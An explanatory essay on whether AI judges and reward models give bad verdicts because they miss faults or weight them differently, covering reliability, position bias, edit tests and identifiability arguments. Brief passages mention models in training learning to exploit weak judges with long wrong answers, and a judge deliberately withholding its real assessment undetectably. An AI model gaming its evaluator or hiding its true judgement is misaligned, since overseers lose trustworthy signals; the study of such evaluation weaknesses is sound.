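# Whether AI evaluators' judgements of quality reflect perceptual capability or preference

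## What is the difference between recognising quality and preferring it?

AI systems now do much of the evaluation of other AI systems. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to score a text or pick the better of two. A reward model is more specialised and learns from comparisons between answers to give each new answer a single number. Developers use both to train new models, and also use judges to grade benchmarks and clean datasets. Both sometimes favour the worse answer. A judge may do so because it missed a fault, or because it detected the fault but gave it too little weight, and the remedy depends on which happened.

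A researcher on an AI safety programme checked thirty verdicts by hand and found that an AI judge had passed a response that didn't address the user's query. In its written explanation, the judge correctly noted that the response discussed a different subject and called this a failure to address the query. It then passed the response because its guideline covered only false claims about the subject of the query, and the response made no claims about that subject.

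The judge apparently read the response well enough, but its rule for turning observations into a verdict let the response through. One more line in the guideline would have caught it, but the researcher doubted that any guideline could list every way of failing. The researcher concluded that the failure rate reported by a judge that follows its instructions literally is a lower bound on the true rate. That seems too strong, since such a judge can also fail a good answer on a technicality. A written explanation is also weak evidence of what produced a verdict. Still, the case shows that a judge can accurately describe a fault and approve the response in the same output.

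### What judges and reward models are for

Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, proposed using language models to judge chatbots. They compared the models' verdicts with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public, and found that strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The prompt for such a judge typically names criteria. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, lists correctness, relevance, coherence and instruction following. Each of these is an attribute, a single quality that a judge can assess separately, while the overall score or choice is the verdict.

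*DKL* (2026), a paper on how language models learn new knowledge, illustrates the everyday uses of AI judges. One judge, Llama 3.1 70B, rated question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the researchers discarded every pair that scored below 10. This filter removed about 71% of the pairs that humans had marked as ill-formed and cut the larger of two question sets from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. A second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, then marked the answers of the models under test as right or wrong. To check that judge, the researchers compared its verdicts with the majority opinion of human annotators, which served as the reference label.

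When an AI judge's verdicts are used as the reward in training, a model learns to give answers that the judge rates highly. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set-up in which GPT-4o compares a model's answer to a factual question with the known answer, and the model earns a reward of 1 if GPT-4o finds it correct and 0 otherwise. For tasks with no known answer, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained judges on the annotations of a single model, the "gold-standard judge", and scored them by their agreement with it. A verdict therefore counted as correct if it matched that model's verdict, even where that verdict reflected the model's own preferences.

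### Three judges and one faulty summary

Suppose a council publishes a report on closing a library, and two systems summarise it. Summary A correctly gives the decision, the date and the yearly saving in two sentences. Summary B adds the objections, the vote and the plans for staff, but gives the saving as £4 million instead of £400,000. The person who set the task cares mostly about accuracy and would reject B.

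Give each summary marks out of ten for two attributes. A has 10 for accuracy and 3 for richness; B has 5 for accuracy and 9 for richness. A judge multiplies each mark by a weight, adds the results, and passes any summary that reaches its pass mark. Three judges can accept B by three different routes:

| | Accuracy mark it gives B | Weights (accuracy, richness) | Pass mark | Score of A | Score of B | Verdict on B | Choice between A and B |
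|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task-setter's standard | 5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 7 | 8.6 | 5.8 | Reject | A |
| Judge that misses the error | 10 | 0.8, 0.2 | 7 | 8.6 | 9.8 | Accept | B |
| Judge that puts richness first | 5 | 0.2, 0.8 | 7 | 4.4 | 8.2 | Accept | B |
| Judge that passes nearly everything | 5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 3 | 8.6 | 5.8 | Accept | A |

Perception is a judge's ability to tell which attributes an output has, and to what degree. The judge that misses the error fails only in perception. It uses the same weights and pass mark as the task-setter, and it would reject B if someone pointed out the wrong figure.

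Priorities are the weights a judge gives to different attributes in reaching a verdict. The judge that puts richness first has already found the error, so pointing it out again would not change its verdict. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes perception from what it calls prioritisation. In its similar opening example, two responses are both correct, but one is richer in detail and the other is short and direct, and different users may reasonably want different ones. The paper also cautions that weights estimated from a judge's choices describe its behaviour, not its internal computation. The same caution applies to verbs like "see" and "value" when the subject is a language model.

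Strictness is how much evidence of quality or fault a judge needs before it passes or rejects something. The judge that passes nearly everything ranks the two summaries correctly, but its pass mark is too low for the ranking to matter. Real judges differ in strictness, and these differences don't track their ability. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared each judge's scores with the average of a panel. On the benchmark MT-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge and also the strongest model by the panel's consensus. On a second benchmark, MindEval, it was among the harshest judges, so strictness may not be a stable trait of a model. Here, "preference" covers both priorities and strictness, meaning whatever turns perceived attributes into a verdict.

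Random noise also causes bad verdicts. A judge with sound perception and the right preference may still occasionally accept B, because language models usually draw their output partly at random. This noise has no consistent direction, so averaging many runs reduces it, but no amount of averaging would remove the three errors in the table.

### Turning scores into choices

The most common kind of reward model builds noise in from the start. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the training method of that name, sets out step by step. Each item has a hidden strength p, and the probability that a judge chooses A over B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, so that p = e^r, turns this into

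P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Take the judge that passes nearly everything, and treat its scores of 8.6 for A and 5.8 for B as the scores in the formula. The difference is 2.8, and the judge chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2.8), or about 94%. In the remaining 6% of comparisons it picks B, though its underlying scores have not changed.

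The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 3 to both leaves it at 94%. A judge's general leniency therefore doesn't affect a comparison, which is why the judge that passes B would still choose A over it. The formula also doesn't show where a score came from. If B scores 9.8, the judge may have missed the error, or it may have caught it and decided that the rest of the summary more than made up for it. A reward model, which learns its scores from raters' choices, represents both possibilities with the same number.

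### Sibley on taste

Philosophers of art distinguished noticing from liking long before reward models existed. *Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) observes that anyone with normal eyes and ears can report that a painting uses pale colours or that a novel has many characters. It takes taste to say that the painting lacks balance or that the characters never come to life. Sibley uses "taste" to mean "an ability to notice or discern things", and expressly sets aside its other sense, personal preference or liking.

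Sibley also separates noticing aesthetic qualities from giving verdicts. He distinguishes the question of how a turned-up nose and a pointed chin make a face piquant from the question of how piquancy, balance or depth make a work aesthetically good, and complains that most writers have run the two together. *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic*, a companion paper that first appeared in 1965 (Sibley, 2001), treats verdicts as purely evaluative and separate from both aesthetic and non-aesthetic judgements. Deciding whether a summary is tightly organised would need taste in his sense, while catching the wrong figure in summary B would need only careful reading against the report.

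Sibley imagines a man without aesthetic sensitivity who studies which objects people call delicate, works out some rules, and often gives the right answer. He guesses that an object is delicate rather than seeing that it is, and a slight change in the object could make his rules fail. An AI evaluator that has learned to associate length with quality would be in much the same position, because it could be right most of the time while perceiving very little of the quality it judges.

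The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) recounts an objection to the philosophical distinction from Ted Cohen and Peter Kivy, who argued that telling a graceful line from an ungraceful one takes no special faculty. A more serious difficulty here is that many attribute words seem to include an evaluation. On one account in the same entry, thinking a pattern elegant already means thinking it beautiful in a certain way. Jerrold Levinson replies that some such qualities, for example starkness and grimness, need not count for or against a work. Martínez Marín and Schellekens, in *Aesthetic Taste*, go further and doubt that taste is purely discernment, since an older tradition, that of Hume and Kant, grounds it in feeling. "Insightful" and "clear", as attributes of a chatbot's answer, look more like "elegant" than like "contains a wrong number". Perception and preference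 will be hard to separate for attributes of that kind, though they remain easy to separate for the misreported saving.

### Why the cause of a bad verdict matters

The three judges in the library example would harm training in different ways. The judge that misses the error would reward rich summaries with hidden mistakes, and a model in training could learn to produce more of them. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* similarly warns that weaker judges may mark very long but incorrect answers as correct, and that the model then learns to exploit the judge. The judge that puts richness first would have a similar effect, even though it notices the errors. The judge that passes nearly everything might teach the model nothing. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, samples several responses to each query and learns from the differences between their rewards, so a group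 of responses that all get the same reward provides no learning signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore counts how often a judge gives every response in a group the same reward.

The remedies differ as well. A judge that cannot detect a fault needs more capability or more information, and money may be better spent on information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied only the material they gave to judges on seven public benchmarks. Across three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, the material mattered more than the choice of judge. They also had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that lacked the material those answers had to respect. The answers ended up worse on both instruction following and question answering, and on instruction following they got worse with every round. In the library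 case, a judge that had the two summaries but not the council's report could not determine which saving was right, however capable it was.

More material would not help the judge that puts richness first, but scale does seem to help with some of what looks like bad preference. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained judges with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). It found that the larger ones were more accurate and, among judges that write out their assessments, less swayed by superficial cues. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test that padded responses with empty text. The measured bias towards length fell from 0.547 in the smallest judge to roughly 0.13 in the strongest family, though the comparison covers only one dataset and eight judges. It is also unclear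 what improved, because a judge that favours padding may have mistaken it for content, which is a failure of perception, or may simply put a high weight on length.

Cao and colleagues come closer to isolating priorities. They kept each judge's attribute comparisons and used reference labels to refit only the weight given to each attribute. Average agreement with those labels on new cases rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and it rose for all 21 judges, which ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. So even very large judges had been weighting attributes in a way that matched the labels less well than it could have. Some of the labels record human or AI preferences, and a judge that departs from them may be applying a different standard that suits another purpose, so the gain does not measure how bad the judges' original priorities were.

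## What does a consistent judge prove?

The simplest check on a judge is to ask it the same question again. Social scientists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it tracks the quality they want to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) applies these terms to language-model judges. Random error changes from one repetition to the next and lowers reliability. Systematic error shifts every result in the same direction, so it lowers validity without affecting reliability. In the library example, a judge that never notices the wrong figure and a judge that always puts richness first would both accept summary B every time, so repeating the question would not reveal either tendency.

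Early work mostly defended the validity of judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the comparison is often loose. They looked at three papers that tested judges on SummEval, a widely used set of human-rated news summaries. One gave its judge the original definition of fluency with irrelevant material added, another used its own definition, and the third gave none. Even with matching definitions, noise limits how high the correlation can be.

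### The ceiling that noise sets

Classical test theory, the standard theory of test scores, splits a judge's score X into two parts, X = T + E. T is the average score that the judge would give over endless repetitions, and E is the noise in one particular run. Reliability ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from T, or Var(T) / Var(X). If the noise is unrelated to the real quality Q, then

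corr(X, Q) = √ρ × corr(T, Q)

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the correlation between a judge's score X and true quality Q cannot exceed √ρ, where ρ is the score's reliability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured a reliability of about 0.58 for single scores from GPT-4o-mini, so one score from that judge could correlate with true quality at about 0.76 at most. Averaging ten scores would raise the reliability to 0.93 and the maximum correlation to about 0.97.

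The ceiling can be high even when the correlation is low, because T is only the judge's own long-run average, and the theory doesn't assume that this average measures quality. A judge that scored answers purely by length would have a reliability of 1, but its scores might not correlate with accuracy.

Researchers can also easily put the wrong reliability figure into the formula. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every item was known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge's verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5223. KR-20 is a common reliability coefficient that measures how consistently a test's items rank whatever is being scored. Using it as ρ would cap the judge's correlation with the correct totals at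 0.72, yet the actual correlation was 0.921. KR-20 counts it as error when an answer satisfies one checklist item and fails another, even if the judge marked both correctly. The correct verdicts, which contained no judging error, had almost the same KR-20, 0.5231.

Zhu then simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu therefore criticises a published method that treats reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge, since a low value may only mean that the answers were similar. The 0.58 above may be low for the same reason, because the answers in that study were all good and averaged over 9 out of 10.

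Aggregation can also make a judge look more stable than it is. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by a judge's comparisons. Each judge scored answers on five criteria and overall. The judges' criterion scores left between 26% and 90% of the variation in their overall scores unexplained. Yet the rankings looked almost perfectly stable once the benchmark's formula had turned the comparisons into ratings. Feuer and colleagues treat much of the unexplained variation as noise, but some of it could equally be a steady preference for something outside the five criteria.

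### Fifty repetitions of one comparison

Yagubyan had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge answers to 29 tasks in ten categories such as coding, writing and ethics. Each task had two good answers, one by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at the default level of randomness, with the order of the answers shuffled, and also scored each answer separately 50 times. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the verdict differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair.

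The average flip rate was 13.6%, so a judge agreed with its usual verdict about 86% of the time. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because the instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. Each judge had eight tasks with a flip rate above 20%, and the highest rate was 56%. A flip rate can exceed 50% because a tie counts as a third outcome.

Some of this flipping is compatible with good perception. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge is equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal scores, however carefully it has read them. The separate scores suggest that many pairs were nearly equal, since the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Flipping between answers of very different quality would be more worrying, but this experiment contained few such pairs.

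The two judges chose the same majority winner on 22 of the 29 tasks, or 76%. Cohen's kappa was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In three cases GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner. Yagubyan interprets this as a difference in decision thresholds, which this report calls strictness. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests. Running more trials doesn't settle such disagreements, because it only establishes the judge's usual verdict under one prompt. A majority of 11 trials matched the 50-trial majority 95% of the time.

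The flip rate also mixes noise with reactions to order, because the answers were shuffled within the 50 trials. Lowering the randomness setting to zero reduced the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, with one task still at 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small computational differences between runs. But a deterministic judge that always chose the first answer would also flip half the time if someone kept swapping the answers.

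### When the order of the answers decides

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its position. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 tasks, which is statistically significant, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be due to chance. The GPT-4o-mini result is hard to interpret because, as Yagubyan concedes, the model wrote the answers it favoured, and self-preference may explain part of the result.

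A cleaner test runs every comparison in both orders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this for 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B also had test-retest reliability above 0.95, so they were among the most repeatable judges and the most biased. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always chose the first slot would get a perfect test-retest score. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, found the same combination in Gemini 3 Pro, whose repeated verdicts matched 83–87% of the time in a fixed order but shifted sharply when the order changed.

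Other judges are also often inconsistent when the answers are swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared 1,120 pairs in both orders and counted the verdicts that failed to reverse. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgements of advertising in chatbot answers, found an average rate of 31.4% across eight judges.

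The direction and size of the bias depend on the judge and the material. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 comparisons of summaries. It chose the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot in both orders once. Norman and colleagues found a modest bias of 0.041 in the same model on MT-Bench. Scoring one answer at a time doesn't fully avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores or the criteria also biases verdicts.

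A judge can detect a real difference in quality and still choose by position. Suppose its underlying scores favour answer A by 1, and the first slot adds a bonus of 2. With A first, A's total advantage is 3, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 95% chance of winning. With A second, its total advantage is −1 and its chance falls to 27%. The judge usually picks the first slot in both orders, but averaging 3 and −1 recovers the content advantage of 1. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, as we would expect from this arithmetic. An unstable verdict is therefore evidence of poor perception only if the order has been balanced and the answers clearly differ in quality.

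### Two identical texts

If a judge compares two identical texts, the only right verdict is a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call any other verdict "dark current", after the faint signal that a light sensor produces in darkness. They gave two Qwen models 102 answers from the benchmark RewardBench 2, each paired with an exact copy, under both a neutral prompt and a stricter one. Neither model picked a winner in any comparison. In a follow-up with two other models, one picked a winner in 2 of 102 comparisons under the neutral prompt.

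An earlier experiment shows how this test can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of blank inputs but in none of the 40 comparisons of real text. Pooling the two sets gives a false-preference rate of 67%, which does not measure how the model handles real text.

Different texts of equal quality were much harder to judge. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs in which both answers met the same listed requirements in different words, and tested each pair in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B always picked a winner, but on 58 pairs it chose the same slot both times. Qwen2.5 14B picked a winner almost every time. It chose the same slot on 32 pairs, but on 27 it chose the same answer in both orders, so it was responding to some difference between the texts. The list of requirements cannot show whether that difference mattered, and the model may have had a stable preference for an unlisted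 attribute. The problem disappeared with a narrower criterion, when three other models were told to compare programs only on correctness. They called a tie on all 96 pairs of differently written but equivalent programs.

A judge that answers "tie" to everything would pass the identical-text test. Under the stricter prompt, Qwen2.5 32B never picked a winner between duplicates, but its rate of choosing the better of two different answers fell from 82.4% to 58.8%, mostly because it called more ties. It may have become stricter about naming a winner without losing any ability to tell the answers apart. Checking this requires other methods, such as Rasch models, which estimate a judge's severity separately from the quality of what it judges.

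### Edits that should change the verdict

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested both halves of validity together. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed, and then made small edits to the claims. For a judge J, a claim x and an edit T, they define two measures:

- Stability: S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)], over edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged.
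- Responsiveness: R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)], over edits that change the correct verdict.

A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither number constrains the other, so a good judge must score highly on both.

The substantive edits changed either the scope or the strength of a claim. Scope edits widened what a claim covered, so that "may improve performance in this basin" became a claim about all basins. Strength edits made a claim more certain without widening it, for example by deleting a hedge, dropping a condition or adding "substantially". The control edits changed formatting, register or word order. One model generated the edits, and a model from another family checked them. Three human annotators, who did not know which sentence was the original, then judged whether either sentence claimed more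 than the evidence supported. Their pairwise agreement was 85%. The final set had 246 substantive edits and 96 controls.

Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a graded score and set the cut-off between verdicts themselves, so that every judge was at least 90% stable. Stability averaged 94.5%, but responsiveness averaged 31.9%, meaning that the judges kept the same verdict after about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed it.

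| Judge | Repeats its own grade | Stability (S) | Responsiveness (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.41 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.83 | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.00 | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.68 | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.98 | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.97 | 0.979 | 0.093 |

The most responsive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also the least repeatable. It gave the same item the same grade only 41% of the time, even with randomness set to zero, yet it responded to six times as many real changes as Llama 4 Scout. Noise cannot explain much of that lead, because Haiku's verdict changed after only 8% of the control edits.

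All seven judges responded more to scope edits (0.383 on average) than to strength edits (0.262). They changed their verdict after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but after 21% of edits that removed a hedge. A judge could do well on quantifiers by penalising the word "all" wherever it appears, as Sibley's man does with his rules for delicacy. The study doesn't rule this out, because none of its control edits added an "all" that the evidence supported.

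The evidence is narrower than the headline claim. Annotators disagreed too often about two of the five types of control edit, both of which added length, so the stability finding covers only the other three. The study is described as covering four domains but gives no separate results for them. According to the abstract, prompting for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the body of the paper lists that experiment as not measured.

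A judge could agree with human labels fairly often without responding to the substance of an answer. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and fragments of words, and these matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

### Missed, or noticed and discounted?

Chen and colleagues conclude that judges "largely miss" increases in strength, but their measure, R, doesn't establish that. R records whether the verdict changed, so a judge that notices a missing hedge but gives it little weight will produce the same R as one that never noticed it. A judge might also lower its grade slightly without crossing the cut-off, which would be a matter of strictness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may register a change that its verdict is too coarse to express.

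An early version of the test supports this reply. In that version, the model that checked the edits could reject any that it didn't think had widened the claim. It rejected all 12 valid strength edits, and in each note it acknowledged the change but denied that it mattered. This model was doing a different task, but if its notes were accurate, it perceived every change and discounted it.

The reply doesn't excuse the judges, since they were told to assess whether a claim went beyond its evidence, and a missing hedge is directly relevant to that. It does affect the remedy, since a judge that discounts hedges may only need to be told to count them. High responsiveness is easier to interpret than low responsiveness. A judge that changes its verdict after substantive edits but not after superficial ones must be detecting some difference between them, even if it is only a word like "all".

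## Can verdicts alone show whether a judge missed something or wanted something else?

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* discusses two explanations of the line "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The better one says the speaker was too shy to break the awkwardness. The worse one says the speaker felt nervous but started a conversation anyway. A judge that prefers the worse explanation may have misread the line, which the paper calls judgment error, or it may have responded to an irrelevant feature of the explanation, which the paper calls judgment bias. According to the paper, studies of bias often mix up the two. This is easy to do because the probability of a verdict depends on perception multiplied by preference, and only the product can be estimated from verdicts.

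### Acuity times weight

Take two answers, A and B, and subtract B's mark from A's on each attribute. Multiply each difference d by the judge's weight w for that attribute and add the results. The total is the weighted difference, which measures how much better A is by the judge's own priorities. Acuity, written a, measures how sharply the judge's choices respond to real differences, so a judge with an acuity of 0 chooses at random. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives

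P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = a × (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Suppose A is one mark more accurate than B and the two are otherwise equal. A judge with an acuity of 2 that gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 has a weighted difference of 0.5. Multiplying that difference by the acuity gives 1, and the judge chooses A with probability 0.73. A judge with an acuity of 0.5 and a weight of 2 has a weighted difference of 2, which gives the same product and the same probability. The first judge detects differences better but gives accuracy less weight. Even a million repetitions of this comparison would not distinguish the two judges, because both would choose A about 73% of the time.

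*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on tailoring models to individual users, gives the general form of this result. Multiplying every weight and the randomness of the choices by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in inferring players' rewards from their moves in competitive games. Requiring the weights to add up to 1, as in the library example, removes this ambiguity if the comparisons vary enough in their attributes.

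That repair assumes that the judge has the same acuity for every attribute. If acuity varies, two quite different judges can still match:

| | Acuity (accuracy, richness) | Weights (accuracy, richness) | Acuity × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that often overlooks errors | 0.5, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Judge that puts richness first | 1.25, 1.25 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.25, 1 |

Both judges have weights that add up to 1, and they are equally likely to give each verdict on every possible pair. A researcher who assumed equal acuity would conclude that both give richness the most weight, and would be wrong about the judge that often overlooks errors.

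### Close or hidden

The human raters whose choices train reward models raise the same problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. If raters split evenly between two answers, a standard reward model treats the answers as nearly equal, even though one might contain a serious flaw that few raters had time to find.

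In Xing's model, the argument of the logistic function is η + βΔ. Δ is the difference in value that a rater would find after full deliberation, β is the attention the rater gives to the comparison, and η is a default tilt, for example towards the first answer. Xing proves that any set of values can fit the observed choices exactly if the defaults are free to vary. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any values that agree with the majority choice on each pair still fit, given the right level of attention for each pair. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity.

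Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the raters are mostly right. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, so every majority favours the better answer. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices nevertheless ranks B above A. In the model, B's 88% win rate against C counts as evidence of a large difference in value, when the raters had only found that pair easier to compare.

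Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 human votes on chatbots. If the votes reflected a single scale of quality plus noise, about 2.5% of the variation should have been cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The actual figure was 4.2%, a statistically significant excess. Xing concedes that pooling votes from different people and prompts could produce the same pattern, so the result is only weak evidence that attention was the cause.

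### Seeing in reverse

Reversing the sign of both factors also leaves the product unchanged. Suppose again that A is one mark more accurate than B. A judge that sees this correctly but prefers inaccurate answers has an acuity of 1 and a weight of −1. A judge that prefers accurate answers but sees the difference in reverse has an acuity of −1 and a weight of 1. Both choose A with probability 0.27. The second judge may have mixed up which summary was A and which was B, in which case clearer labels would fix its verdicts but not the first judge's. A judge that deliberately withheld its real assessment would also look the same from its verdicts.

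### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out what people value from what they do. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how good it is. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. For an AI judge, the behaviour is its verdicts, the reward function is what it values, and the planner includes its perception.

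They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. The observer must then find a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed behaviour. Every reward function therefore remains possible. Whichever one the observer picks, maximising it could be at least half as bad, by the person's real values, as the worst possible choice.

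The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Some very strange explanations turn out to be among the simplest. Applied to a judge, they are:

- The judge values nothing, and its planner mechanically produces its verdicts.
- The judge is perfectly rational, and all it values is giving exactly the verdicts that it gives.
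- The judge is perfectly irrational. It always does what it values least, and what it values least is giving exactly those verdicts.

In every explanation, applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the strange explanations adds a few lines of code to the behaviour, so it is close to as simple as possible in any reasonable programming language.

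Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation would be more complex, because it has to say which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include the size of each bias. They present this step as a conjecture. It is weaker because a complex explanation could still be the shortest one that generates the behaviour, if it described how the person's mind really works.

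The sign problem doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to a program's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its opposite. In everyday life we reject the reversed explanation because we assume other people are roughly rational and want roughly familiar things. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative and argue that we could not have learned them from observation alone.

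### What modest assumptions can do

The main reply is that fairly modest assumptions are enough. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This rules out planners that behave arbitrarily from one task to the next, but it doesn't solve the sign problem, because a person could be minimising the opposite reward in every task. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal, or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and can learn from those how the person plans.

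They tested both versions on simulated agents moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Learning an agent's biases could recover its rewards better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that learned the biases was only an approximate planner, and this reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it. The experiments didn't show that the assumptions make the problem easy, though they may make it solvable in principle.

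Other work confirms that knowing or assuming one side helps to reveal the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if the observer knows how noisy the choices are, two sets of values produce the same choice probabilities when they differ only by a constant added to every value. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that the choices of evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did can still reveal their values, up to an added constant, under certain assumptions about what they believe happened in the rest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the opposite approach with an example from tennis. If we assume that a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0, we can learn about the server's beliefs from their choice of serves.

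For AI judges, though, the choice of assumption can decide the question in advance. A researcher who assumes that a judge values accuracy, because its prompt tells it to, will interpret every false answer it accepts as a missed error. If the researcher assumes instead that the judge notices every error, the same verdicts will suggest that it gives accuracy little weight. Either assumption needs evidence other than the verdicts.

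### Chase and Sanborn

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) asks whether there is always a fact about which explanation is right. He imagines two coffee tasters at Maxwell House, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep the flavour constant. Both loved the coffee when they started six years ago, and neither likes it now. Chase says that the coffee tastes the same as ever but that his standards have become more sophisticated. Sanborn says that his standards are the same but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds, so the coffee no longer tastes as it did. Chase reports a change in preference and Sanborn a change in perception.

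Either man could be wrong. Chase's sense of taste may have drifted too slowly for him to notice, and Sanborn may be misremembering how the coffee used to taste. Each man's perception and preferences may also both have changed a little. Introspection can't settle it, because perception and preference both shape their memories and opinions.

Dennett goes further and doubts that the question always has an answer. An experienced beer drinker might deny that beer is an acquired taste, on the grounds that nobody comes to like the taste of the first sip. On this view, beer tastes different once you enjoy it, and the enjoyment is part of the taste. If so, Chase can't subtract his dislike from his experience and check whether the rest has stayed the same. Dennett compares this with people who adapt within days to glasses that turn everything upside down. It would be odd to insist that either their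 visual field has turned the right way up again or the rest of their mind has turned upside down to match.

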